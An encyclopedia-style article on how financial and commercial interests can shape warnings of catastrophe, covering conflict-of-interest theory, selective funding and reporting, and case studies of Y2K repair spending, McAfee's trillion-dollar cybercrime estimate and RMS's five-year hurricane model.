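# Financial and commercial interests behind warnings of catastrophe from climate change and technology

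## How an interest can shape a warning

A warning of catastrophe is a public statement that some development, such as a warming climate, a software fault or a new kind of machine, could end in collapse, ruin or mass death. Many people who issue such warnings gain if others believe them. A consultant may sell the repair, an insurer may raise its prices, a campaign group may collect donations, and a company may win a rule that hampers its rivals. Others gain from denial. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that asbestos companies were among the first to notice what their product did to workers' lungs, and kept the finding to themselves. Scholars of medicine, economics, philosophy and foreign policy have developed terms for such situations, and most of these terms also apply to warnings about climate and technology.

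Catastrophic framing means presenting a risk chiefly through its worst possible outcome, such as collapse, ruin or extinction. It can be perfectly fair, since some risks matter mainly because of their worst case. The trouble starts when the speaker leaves out how likely that case is. The political scientist Benjamin Friedman gives an example in the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*. Someone warns a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches, and illustrates the danger with stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story is true, and the beginner comes away with a badly wrong idea of the danger. (The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, favours a smaller American military role abroad, so it has a position of its own to defend when it writes about exaggerated threats.)

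### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a speaker's money, job or loyalties could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not they do. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), written for American medicine, distinguishes a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study, from a secondary one, such as income. A conflict exists when circumstances put the primary interest at risk from the secondary one. A researcher who owns shares in the company whose drug she is testing therefore has a conflict from the first day of the trial, even if she runs it flawlessly. People accused of a conflict tend to answer that they would never let money sway them, but the conflict exists even if that is true. Defining the term by circumstances is practical because outsiders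 can rarely establish a motive, and a fair attempt would mean prying into hundreds of small decisions.

Money is only one kind of secondary interest. People also want promotion and recognition, including recognition for having foreseen a disaster. An organisation founded to fight a danger needs that danger to keep looking serious. A person who has argued for a view for twenty years has a personal stake in it, even without a financial one. Rules on conflicts of interest focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, but the National Academies chapter states that money does not necessarily corrupt more than other interests.

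Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in a May 2023 interview with VentureBeat, the day after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Dietterich pointed out that the nonprofits warning of extinction raise their funds by convincing donors that the danger is real. He did not question their sincerity, and he said that researchers like him also get grants by convincing agencies and companies that better software will bring benefits.

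Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The National Academies recommend assessing how large the gain is relative to the person's normal income, how long and close the relationship has been, how much latitude the person has, and how much harm a biased judgement would do. Latitude deserves special attention in warnings of rare disasters, because someone forecasting an event that has never happened has few standard methods to follow and may wait decades for a result that could prove the forecast wrong.

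The usual remedy is disclosure, a public statement of who funds a speaker and what else the speaker stands to gain. According to the National Academies chapter, disclosure is necessary in most cases but not sufficient. A truthful disclosure can still hide the size of a payment, as when a researcher who received $200,000 reports "over $20,000."

### Three routes from money to message

Money can change what the public hears about a danger without anyone lying. This can happen when funders choose whom to support, put pressure on the speakers they fund, or pay to publicize people who already believe what they are saying.

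Funding selection occurs when donors spread a view by funding people who already hold it. Suppose a hundred researchers study a hazard and ten of them think it could end civilisation. A donor who shares their fear pays for those ten to hire staff, publish and travel. Within a few years the field looks much more worried, though nobody in it has changed their mind. An industry that preferred calm could get the opposite result by funding the ten least worried. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this second case "industrial selection" and stress that the scientists involved are earnest. They add that the effect compounds because funded researchers publish more, win promotion and go on to shape the field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) likewise traces bias in the scientific record to companies' choice of whom to support, even without fraud or interference.

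People who have already taken money can be pressured by their funders, though seldom through direct orders. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly. Nobody has to tell her what to say, because her next job depends on how strongly she testifies in this one. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) describes a similar "chilling effect" in universities, where one company's favour can make a career, and proposes that companies fund organisations instead of named individuals. Employees are even less free to speak, since technology firms commonly bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval of their papers before publication. In 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported allegations by four Meta staff members that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive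 data about children using its virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

Goldman also cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The comparison does not show what caused the gap. The companies may have chosen friendly investigators or held back bad results, or they may simply have paid only for trials of drugs that already looked promising.

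An interested party can pay to spread a speaker's message without ever contacting the speaker. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that played up the research favourable to cigarettes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a computer simulation of how much this kind of selection could achieve by itself. Its scientists choose between two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists do not know whether it is better or worse than A. In each round they try whichever action they favour, share the results with their neighbours and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policy makers start out doubtful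 about B, run no trials and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policy makers only the ones in which B happened to do badly.

The results the propagandist forwards are all real, and the scientists who produced them are unbiased. Yet under many settings the scientists became nearly certain that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. On average, each round multiplies a policy maker's belief in B by two factors, one above 1 for what the scientists report and one below 1 for what the propagandist forwards. If their product is below 1, more research moves policy makers further from the truth. The propagandist did best when studies were small, when the true difference was slight and when policy makers consulted few scientists. Paying for new research also helped the propagandist, but often less than promoting other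 people's research. A propagandist with money for a thousand trials would do best to run a thousand one-trial studies and publish only those in which B failed.

Weatherall and colleagues were studying how sponsors deny harm. But small studies err in both directions, so a sponsor who wanted to cause alarm could also choose the results that suited it. Selective reporting can mislead even without a sponsor. When the researchers replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who, out of fairness, reported one result for each side, the policy makers were slower to accept the truth.

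### Bootleggers and Baptists

Profit-seekers and moral campaigners sometimes want the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some companies were afraid he would succeed. He explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists supply the public argument, the bootleggers quietly help the politicians, and regulators get a rule that is easy to administer.

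Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that the bootlegger cares more about the details of a rule than its principle. He wants a ban on Sunday liquor sales but would hate a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's main example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive smoke-cleaning equipment on every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Environmental groups approved, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because new power stations could no longer avoid the equipment by burning cleaner coal. In the early 1990s, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply, reported quarterly earnings of $86.6 million, up 81% on the year before.

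None of this shows that the smoke was harmless or the owl safe. The theory explains who supports a rule, but not whether the rule is good. It is also too easy to apply, because almost every regulation helps somebody. Yandle remarks that once the idea is explained, examples turn up everywhere. A company that profited from a rule may just have been lucky. A record of the company lobbying for the specific clause it profits from would be better evidence. Such a record would also support a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

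### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. The term comes from the study of American foreign policy, especially the debate over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to raise concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They concede that many scholars consider this definition imperfect. One difficulty is judging forecasts in hindsight. An official who cannot see inside a hostile state may have good reason to plan for the worst, so a forecast that turned out wrong in 2004 may still have been reasonable in 2002.

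Interest is only one possible cause of an exaggerated warning. Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four families: honest uncertainty, mental bias, domestic political incentives, and a nation's idea of itself. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in which people who were led to think of their country as powerful relied more on intuition and saw more threat abroad. These results point to a cause that involves no payment, so an exaggerated warning is weak evidence that somebody paid for it.

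The Cato Institute chapter predicts which dangers people will exaggerate where incentives matter. If the response to a threat brings large benefits to a few organisations and spreads its cost thinly over everyone, those organisations will promote the threat and hardly anyone will have reason to object. They may keep promoting it after it has faded, or promote it harder, because their budgets are then at risk. By the same reasoning, a real danger may get little attention if the response would impose large costs on a few and spread its benefits thinly. The theory therefore gives reason to suspect both alarm and calm, depending on who would pay for the response.

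### How far an interested warning should move a listener

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a similar mistake, in which people dismiss a factory owner's pollution study as self-serving although it may be sound. Tobacco companies, for example, promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so anyone who dismissed the warning because of its sponsor would have been wrong.

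*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, by the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002), explains why it is an error to treat an unreliable source as an anti-reliable one. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time, so its "yes" is no reason to believe "no". Counting an interested warning as evidence against the danger would mean assuming that the speaker warns more often when there is nothing to fear than when the danger is real.

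A listener who cannot check the science can still use other evidence. Goldman lists five kinds that are available to a layperson: the arguments, the agreement of other experts, and the speaker's credentials, track record and interests. How much a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the danger depends on how much more likely the speaker is to warn if the danger is real than if it is not. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so the prior chance is 10%. A disinterested source warns of 80% of the real dangers and 10% of the others, which gives 80 sound warnings and 90 false alarms. A listener who hears one of these warnings should put the chance that the danger is real at 80 in 170, or about 47%. A source that gains from alarm warns of 95% of the real dangers and 60% of the others, which gives 95 sound warnings and 540 false alarms. A warning from this source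 raises the chance only to about 15%.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Gains from denial | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |

A warning from an interested source still raises the chance that the danger is real, but only slightly. Its silence is stronger evidence, because a firm that sells the remedy rarely keeps quiet about a real danger. That silence lowers the chance from 10% to about 1.4%, further than a disinterested source's silence would. The last row shows the opposite case, a company that gains from denial. Its reassurance should comfort a listener very little, but its warning raises the chance in this example as much as a neutral party's would. It takes experiments to show whether real audiences adjust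 in anything like this way.

### Four questions for each case

Nobody knows these percentages for a real company or campaign group. Four questions help to estimate them.

Claims about who gains from a warning should rest on accounts, contracts, tax filings and lobbying records rather than a critic's guess about motive. Investigators also have to look for those who gain if the public ignores the warning.

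One test is whether the message changed when the speaker's interest or audience changed. A speaker who gave the same warning before the money arrived, and now gives it to investors, lawmakers and the public alike, has probably not altered it under pressure. The test can't rule out funding selection, in which funders choose people who already hold a view and no one's message changes.

A warning that loses its speaker money, position or freedom of action is harder to explain by self-interest. Such a loss makes a false alarm less likely, but it does not make the speaker right. Klement imagines a politician whose stand on gun control drives away campaign donors. One may admire her courage, but it would be a fallacy to infer from it that her policy is correct.

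Agreement from people without the stake makes a warning much more credible if they reached their view independently. In the example, a second disinterested and independent source would raise the chance from 47% to about 88%. Goldman proves that a second source adds nothing if it is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. Ten experts funded by the same donor may each have thought the question through alone, but if the donor could have found ten people to give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, their number is no evidence of the danger.

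## The year 2000 bug and the cost of cybercrime: warnings from firms that sold the remedy

Because of the year 2000 bug, computers around the world were due to misread the date on 1 January 2000. Martyn Thomas, who had managed the year 2000 practice of a large accountancy firm, recalls in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that newspapers reported fears of power cuts, failing water supplies and vanished bank records. Very little went wrong in the end, after organisations had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Some of that money went to firms that had helped to raise the alarm.

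### The fault and the market for repairs

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, such as 68 for 1968. They expected their programs to be long out of use by the end of the century. The shortcut works as long as all the dates fall in the same century. For a loan made in 1995, a program running in 1998 subtracts 95 from 98 and gets three years. In 2000 it subtracts 95 from 00 and gets minus 95. It might then charge absurd interest, reject the record or stop.

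Some engineers foresaw the year 2000 bug about ten years before the boom in repairs, when no one could yet make money from it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson worked for a bank in 1986, when it was installing new software for its customers' accounts. According to *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), his manager noticed the two-digit years and realised that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the end of 1999, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The directors had already approved the system. The response to the manager's warning was "vitriolic", and he resigned in February 1987. The bank later spent a fortune on the repair he had predicted.

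By the late 1990s, some firms had a commercial interest in warnings about the year 2000 bug. Gartner, which sold companies research and advice on technology, estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists several other totals. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, while Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. The research firm International Data Corporation put the worldwide total at $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist put it at $500 billion. Many organisations simply assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code.

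Consultancies earned money by surveying computer systems, contractors by rewriting code, and vendors by selling replacement hardware and software. The totals don't show how much each group earned. They also include work by companies' own programmers and purchases that companies would have made a year or two later anyway.

### What companies had to disclose

In early 1997, only 10% of American public companies' annual reports contained the phrase "Year 2000". Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what these companies tell investors, issued advice that October and made it more specific in January 1998. The share rose to 70%, but many of the statements were vague. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) therefore listed four things for companies to report: their progress, the cost of the work,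 the risks, and their plans in case their systems failed.

A regulator required companies to judge the risk from the year 2000 bug as if their own repairs would fail, unless they had clear evidence that they were ready. They also had to assume that their important suppliers would not be ready, unless those suppliers had promised in writing that they would be. They then had to describe their "most reasonably likely worst case". Thousands of companies therefore published a worst case, whether or not they sold a remedy for the bug.

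The guidance dealt with each company's own exposure and did not require a consultancy to tell its customers how much of its income depended on their fear of the bug. Anderson had seen the results of such non-disclosure before. In the 1970s and 1980s computer manufacturers, who hoped to sell each customer a second mainframe as a backup, sponsored research on how businesses survive disasters. Many of the resulting papers looked academic, and they claimed that the average firm could not last long without its computers. In the early 1990s a bomb in Bishopsgate, in London's financial district, wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but nobody reported any firm going out of business.

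### Why so little happened

The Australian economist John Quiggin doubted the danger in print before 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) he argues that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have prepared only a few critical systems and fixed the rest if they broke. His main evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The date changed without serious trouble in those countries, in eastern Europe, where hardly anyone had prepared, and in small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

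The Senate committee, by contrast, judged the spending necessary. It admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American diagnostic tools and learn from American mistakes, and they did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders had noticed. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign plants and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff overnight.

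The committee also suspected that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had described many. Known American failures included late Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite system and faults in several local emergency telephone services.

Quiggin has a good answer to the point about latecomers. The official warnings had said that someone must check vast numbers of individual devices, and checks made in one country don't cover the devices in another. If Italy really could get by on other people's repairs, Australia might have done the same and saved much of the estimated A$12 billion it spent. Italy's experience shows that exhaustively checking devices outside the critical systems achieved very little, but it doesn't show that the core repairs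 were unnecessary. Italy did work on its critical systems, and a supplier that had corrected its software for American customers could send the same correction to Italian ones.

The experience of small firms is weaker evidence about large ones, because a shop can reset a wrong date on its computer in a minute, whereas a bank with millions of lines of its own code may need years to repair it. In surveys taken before the date change, more than 70% of American companies said they had already experienced year 2000 glitches, but the public had noticed almost none of them. The fault was therefore common and usually easy to repair.

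The clearest sign of exaggeration was the forecast for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical equipment. These chips featured heavily in predictions of social collapse because nobody could reprogram them all in time. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

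Anderson published his own survey three weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight could not have shaped it. Cambridge University's 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges had listed their systems. Some needed new equipment, and some, including hospital-style scanners, would have failed without corrections from their suppliers. Yet none of the bugs found would have seriously disrupted the university, even if staff had ignored them until January. Anderson had initially taken the threat seriously. In 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and fear of the bug was one reason he had bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well.

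Those who judged the preparations afterwards had something at stake. The senators had spent two years urging the country to prepare, so they were assessing their own work. Quiggin had a reputation as a sceptic to defend. Neither the American nor the Australian government compared the costs of its programme with the benefits, so no official study settles whether either programme was worth the money.

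Quiggin also does not think that the sellers of repairs caused the overspending. They amplified a worry that was already widespread, and he finds that they did little lobbying. He puts more weight on the fear of blame. A manager who proposed waiting would have won modest thanks for the savings and might have lost her job over a single failure. Paying for a full programme carried almost no risk for her, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that it had worked. The threat of lawsuits, especially in the United States, also encouraged spending. Managers therefore had good reason to believe a consultant's warning, even though they were paying for it.

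### McAfee's trillion dollars

Unlike the year 2000 warnings, which people could check when the date arrived, estimates of the cost of cybercrime have no set date on which anyone can check them. Companies that sell protection against cybercrime have produced some of the most widely quoted estimates.

In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that businesses worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in the previous year to data theft and cybercrime. The announcement accompanied a study that researchers at Purdue University had helped to write, but the study did not include that figure. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), who traced the figure for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, found that the survey covered about 1,000 executives, whose companies had lost an average of $4.6 million each in intellectual property, or about $4.6 billion in total. A group of McAfee's technology, marketing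 and sales staff then multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. Reaching $1 trillion this way requires more than 200,000 companies losing an average of $4.6 million each.

The Purdue researcher Jackie Rees Ulmer saw a draft of the announcement a few days before its release and told McAfee she was concerned about the number. McAfee's spokesman said Purdue never told the company that the data could not support the number. Purdue University's *Survey suggests economy could lead to cybercrime increase* (2009), a press release about the same study, gave the loss as $4.6 billion and did not mention the trillion-dollar figure. Purdue had its own ties to the industry. Thirteen companies and organisations helped fund its security centre, and McAfee had helped steer $30,000 from a foundation to the university for this work. Its researchers still objected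 in public, and Eugene Spafford, who directed the centre, said he was "kind of appalled" by the trillion-dollar figure.

President Obama used the figure in a speech on cybersecurity in May 2009, and a footnote in his government's policy review cited McAfee's press release. Melissa Hathaway, who oversaw the review, later said she had trusted the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue. In 2012 senators repeated the figure while arguing for a cybersecurity bill.

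They also quoted a figure of $250 billion a year for intellectual property stolen from American companies. General Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, had credited it to the security company Symantec, but Symantec had taken it from elsewhere, and its footnote named the wrong paper. The right paper pointed to a speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said that the number was not its own and referred to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper from the US Chamber of Commerce, which had credited the FBI.

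### How one answer becomes ten billion dollars

Many cybercrime totals come from surveys, and Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) explains why surveys measure these losses so badly. If researchers question 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so every dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national total. If 19 respondents lost $200 each, they would add $760 million. If one more reported a loss of $50,000, that answer would add $10 billion. The survey would then put the national loss at $10.76 billion, with 93% of it coming from one unchecked answer.

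If the twentieth victim really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the total should have been $1.76 billion. Ordinary mistakes in the other direction are too small to offset such an error. If one of the other victims forgets her $200 loss, the total falls by only $40 million. Errors tend to push the total upwards because a reported loss can't be less than zero but can be any amount above it.

In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission questioned 4,917 people about identity theft and estimated the national loss at $15.6 billion. Its staff had excluded two answers that did not hold up, which would have added $37.3 billion and brought the total to $52.9 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Unless losses really fell by two-thirds and then more than tripled, the estimates are mostly noise.

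Further problems arise because victims are rare. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer a survey about crime, the crime will look about five times as common as it is. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, half of the reported cases may be false. The number of useful answers can also be tiny. One firm questioned 4,000 people and found that 4.25% had suffered identity theft. Of these, 1.7% had fallen for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords. That left three people on whom to base a national estimate of phishing losses.

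Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which could gain from high estimates because it sold security products, or from low ones because it also sold the software that many criminals attacked. Their employer's interests matter little here, because anyone can check the arithmetic. Their argument shows that the totals are unreliable, but not that the losses from cybercrime are small. A small survey can also miss the few victims with enormous losses, and many companies hide a break-in or never notice it. Even insurers, who badly needed good figures, lacked them. An executive at the insurer Chubb told a conference in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data".

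McAfee eventually paid for a more careful estimate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, brought in economists and security researchers and in 2013 put the annual American loss at about $100 billion. Its announcement named McAfee as the sponsor (CSIS, 2013). Steve Morgan writes in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime* (2020) that McAfee also cut its worldwide figure from $1 trillion to $300 billion after criticism. McAfee would have kept the higher figure if it had cared only about causing alarm, although a security firm also needs customers to believe its numbers. Morgan, whose company publishes research and a magazine about the security business, thought the original figure was right.

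### Cyber doom and the reply to it

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, extended the criticism from bad statistics to American policy. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, and they were arguing against new regulation of private networks. They called the risks "no doubt real and pressing", but saw threat inflation in the talk of catastrophe, and compared it with the case for invading Iraq. Officials in both debates asked the public to trust evidence that it could not see. Brito and Watkins also described a growing "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors who sold the government protection and might stir up demand for it. (AI companies now warn of cyberattacks carried out with their own products.)

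Brito and Watkins's main example was a 2008 report by a commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Its members included security consultants and computer industry representatives. The commission declared that America was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace, and mentioned that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins answered that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. Even a beginner can do it, and the number of attempts does not show that anybody got in.

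*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed that defence contractors had been drawn to the subject by the money and that the government kept too much of its evidence secret. But it said that researchers had been discussing the same dangers long before the contractors arrived, and that attackers had already struck water systems. It also argued that thousands of attempts a day to find a way into a network are a sign of danger.

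This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the contractors invented the danger. It does less to justify the talk of doom, because readers must rely on experts where there are no published figures, and some of those experts sell security. Later attacks gave the public more evidence. In 2012 Bloomberg reported that a group of Chinese hackers had stolen sensitive information from 20 organisations, including the oil services company Halliburton. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a main source of fuel for the US east coast, to shut it down, though it was running again within a week.

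## Hurricane research, catastrophe models and the insurance industry

Insurers of houses on the Florida coast have much less data on past losses than car insurers, who can set prices from millions of accidents. A town may go fifty years without a severe hurricane, and many of its houses will have been replaced or altered in that time. These insurers therefore rely on catastrophe models, software that estimates insured losses from rare disasters. The companies that sell the models use research by university and government scientists, and some of the companies' customers can charge more when the estimates rise.

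### From simulated storms to a price

A catastrophe model combines information about storms, buildings and damage, which *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data* (Vessey, Baker and colleagues, 2025) calls hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is a simulation of thousands of years of storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability. The exposure is a list of insured buildings, with their locations and rebuilding costs. The vulnerability is the share of a building's value that a given wind or flood would destroy. For each simulated storm, the software calculates the wind at every address, converts it into damage, deducts the part the owner must pay, and adds up the claims.

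In a made-up example, an insurer covers 100,000 houses. In the simulation, a hurricane hits them once every 50 years on average and costs the insurer $1 billion. The average annual loss is therefore $20 million, or $200 per house. The insurer adds its expenses, profit and the cost of having enough money ready for a year when a hurricane hits. Much of that money comes from reinsurers, companies that sell insurance to insurers. If the modeller decides that hurricanes will be 43% more frequent, the average annual loss rises to $286 per house, even though the storms are no stronger.

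More frequent storms also make it more expensive to prepare for a bad year. As Paige St. John (2011) explains in *In a major hurricane, insurers face huge risk*, the standard measure of an insurer's strength is the 100-year loss, the amount it has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. If storms of every size become 43% more frequent, a loss that used to come once in 143 years now comes once in 100. The insurer then has to hold capital or buy reinsurance against that larger loss.

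Reinsurers gain most directly, since they can charge more just when insurers need more cover. St. John reported in *Sarasota Herald-Tribune's Paige St. John Reports on Florida Reinsurance Issues* that Florida insurers spent $1.4 billion on reinsurance in 2004 and nearly three times as much in 2009, though the destructive hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 would have raised that bill in any case. Modelling companies charge subscriptions, so they earn nothing extra for each hurricane they predict, but they need to keep customers who may want a particular answer. Sellers of climate-risk data benefit when investors believe that past weather is a poor guide to future risk. First Street, which began as a nonprofit, now advertises its aim of building climate-risk modelling into "core financial decision-making at a global scale".

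Others gain from a low estimate of hurricane losses, because homeowners pay less for insurance, politicians hear fewer complaints, and thinly funded insurers look sound. In 2011 St. John obtained regulators' confidential records on insurers that covered almost a third of Florida's insured homes. More than a dozen of these insurers risked ruin in a catastrophic hurricane. One was $220 million short of what it would need to cover its 100-year loss.

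### The five-year hurricane rate

Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a California company with revenue of about $200 million a year, was one of three large modelling firms. Like its rivals, it had estimated the frequency of hurricanes from more than a century of records. In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS asked four scientists at an insurance-sponsored conference in Bermuda to stay another day. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) describes what followed.

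The four were Jim Elsner of Florida State University, Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tom Knutson of the US weather and ocean agency (NOAA), and Mark Saunders of University College London. RMS asked them how many more hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would hit the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. They gave four different answers, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. Its expected rate of major hurricanes striking the United States rose from 0.63 a year to 0.90, an increase of 43%.

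Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested they would shift north towards the Carolinas. According to Elsner, the RMS facilitator replied that there was no time. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. "We were just winging it," Elsner said later. Emanuel said he would have been more sceptical if he had known what he learned later, while Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

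St. John writes that all four already believed hurricane activity was rising and that models could predict the change, which many of their colleagues disputed. Choosing four such people could raise the estimate in much the same way as funding selection. Two of them also had links to the market for forecasts. The insurance industry funded Saunders's research centre, and he had argued that insurers could use its predictions to raise their profits by 30%. Elsner had developed a seasonal forecast that helped sell catastrophe bonds, investments whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

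RMS disclosed the four scientists' names and its reasoning when it announced the change in March 2006. Claims Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reports that the company expected average annual losses to rise by 40% along the Gulf Coast and in Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% further north. The southern increase was nearer 50% compared with the baseline RMS had used before 2004. The company's chief research officer acknowledged that scientists disagreed about whether natural cycles or global warming had caused the recent activity, but said all four had agreed that the future rate would be above the long-run average.

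By then the new rate had already affected prices. In December 2005 A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, had said it would use the five-year model to test whether they could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. St. John calculated that the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses, bought more reinsurance from its own parent company, and raised its Florida customers' rates by 47%. St. John accepts that Floridians would have paid more even without the new model, because Katrina alone had convinced insurers that the danger was growing.

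RMS's two main competitors objected that the science did not support promoting a five-year forecast so heavily. Both then produced their own five-year versions, although one, AIR Worldwide, told clients it considered only its long-run model credible.

In Florida, a state commission must approve any model that insurers use to set homeowners' rates. RMS submitted the five-year model in 2007 and withdrew it after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. The reviewers wrote in a draft report that the model failed tests of credibility and bias, and asked why RMS had invited so few scientists. Hemant Shah, the chief executive of RMS, said Florida was suppressing a credible view of the risk "so pricing can be more affordable". Homeowners were only partly protected, because reinsurers in Bermuda could still use the model and Florida insurers passed on their reinsurance costs.

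### How the forecast fared

RMS's model implied that at least 11 hurricanes would strike the United States from 2006 to 2010, most of them in Florida. Four did, none of them in Florida. Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011) reported that the consultancy Karen Clark & Company had compared all three firms' five-year models with actual losses and found that the models had significantly overestimated losses. Clark had an interest too, because she had founded and run AIR Worldwide before setting up her consultancy.

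Shah replied to the Herald-Tribune in a letter, which Pielke (2010) reproduces in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune*, that a probabilistic forecast gives an average and that any five years are a single sample from a wide range of possible outcomes. He was right, and the quiet years did not disprove RMS's rate, but they did make it less likely. If storms strike independently, the chance of four or fewer was about 1.5% if the true average was 11, and about 7% if it was 8.5.

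Shah also wrote in the letter that RMS had by then consulted 17 experts, that the forecasts had stayed "remarkably consistent", and that the same approach would have produced below-average rates in the 1970s and 1980s. He said RMS had kept the scientists at a distance from the commercial implications of their advice, but Elsner recalled growing uneasy in Bermuda when he realised that RMS wanted numbers to put straight into software that helps insurers set rates.

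Roger Pielke Jr., then a professor of environmental science at the University of Colorado, thought the consistency came mainly from RMS's choice of climate models and very little from the experts. In October 2008 RMS had given him and six other experts 30 tiddlywinks each to distribute among 39 models, according to how much they trusted them. Afterwards he ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast. He also thought the set of models leaned towards high estimates. RMS said the experts could have chosen the long-run average, but Pielke said the company had strongly encouraged them not to.

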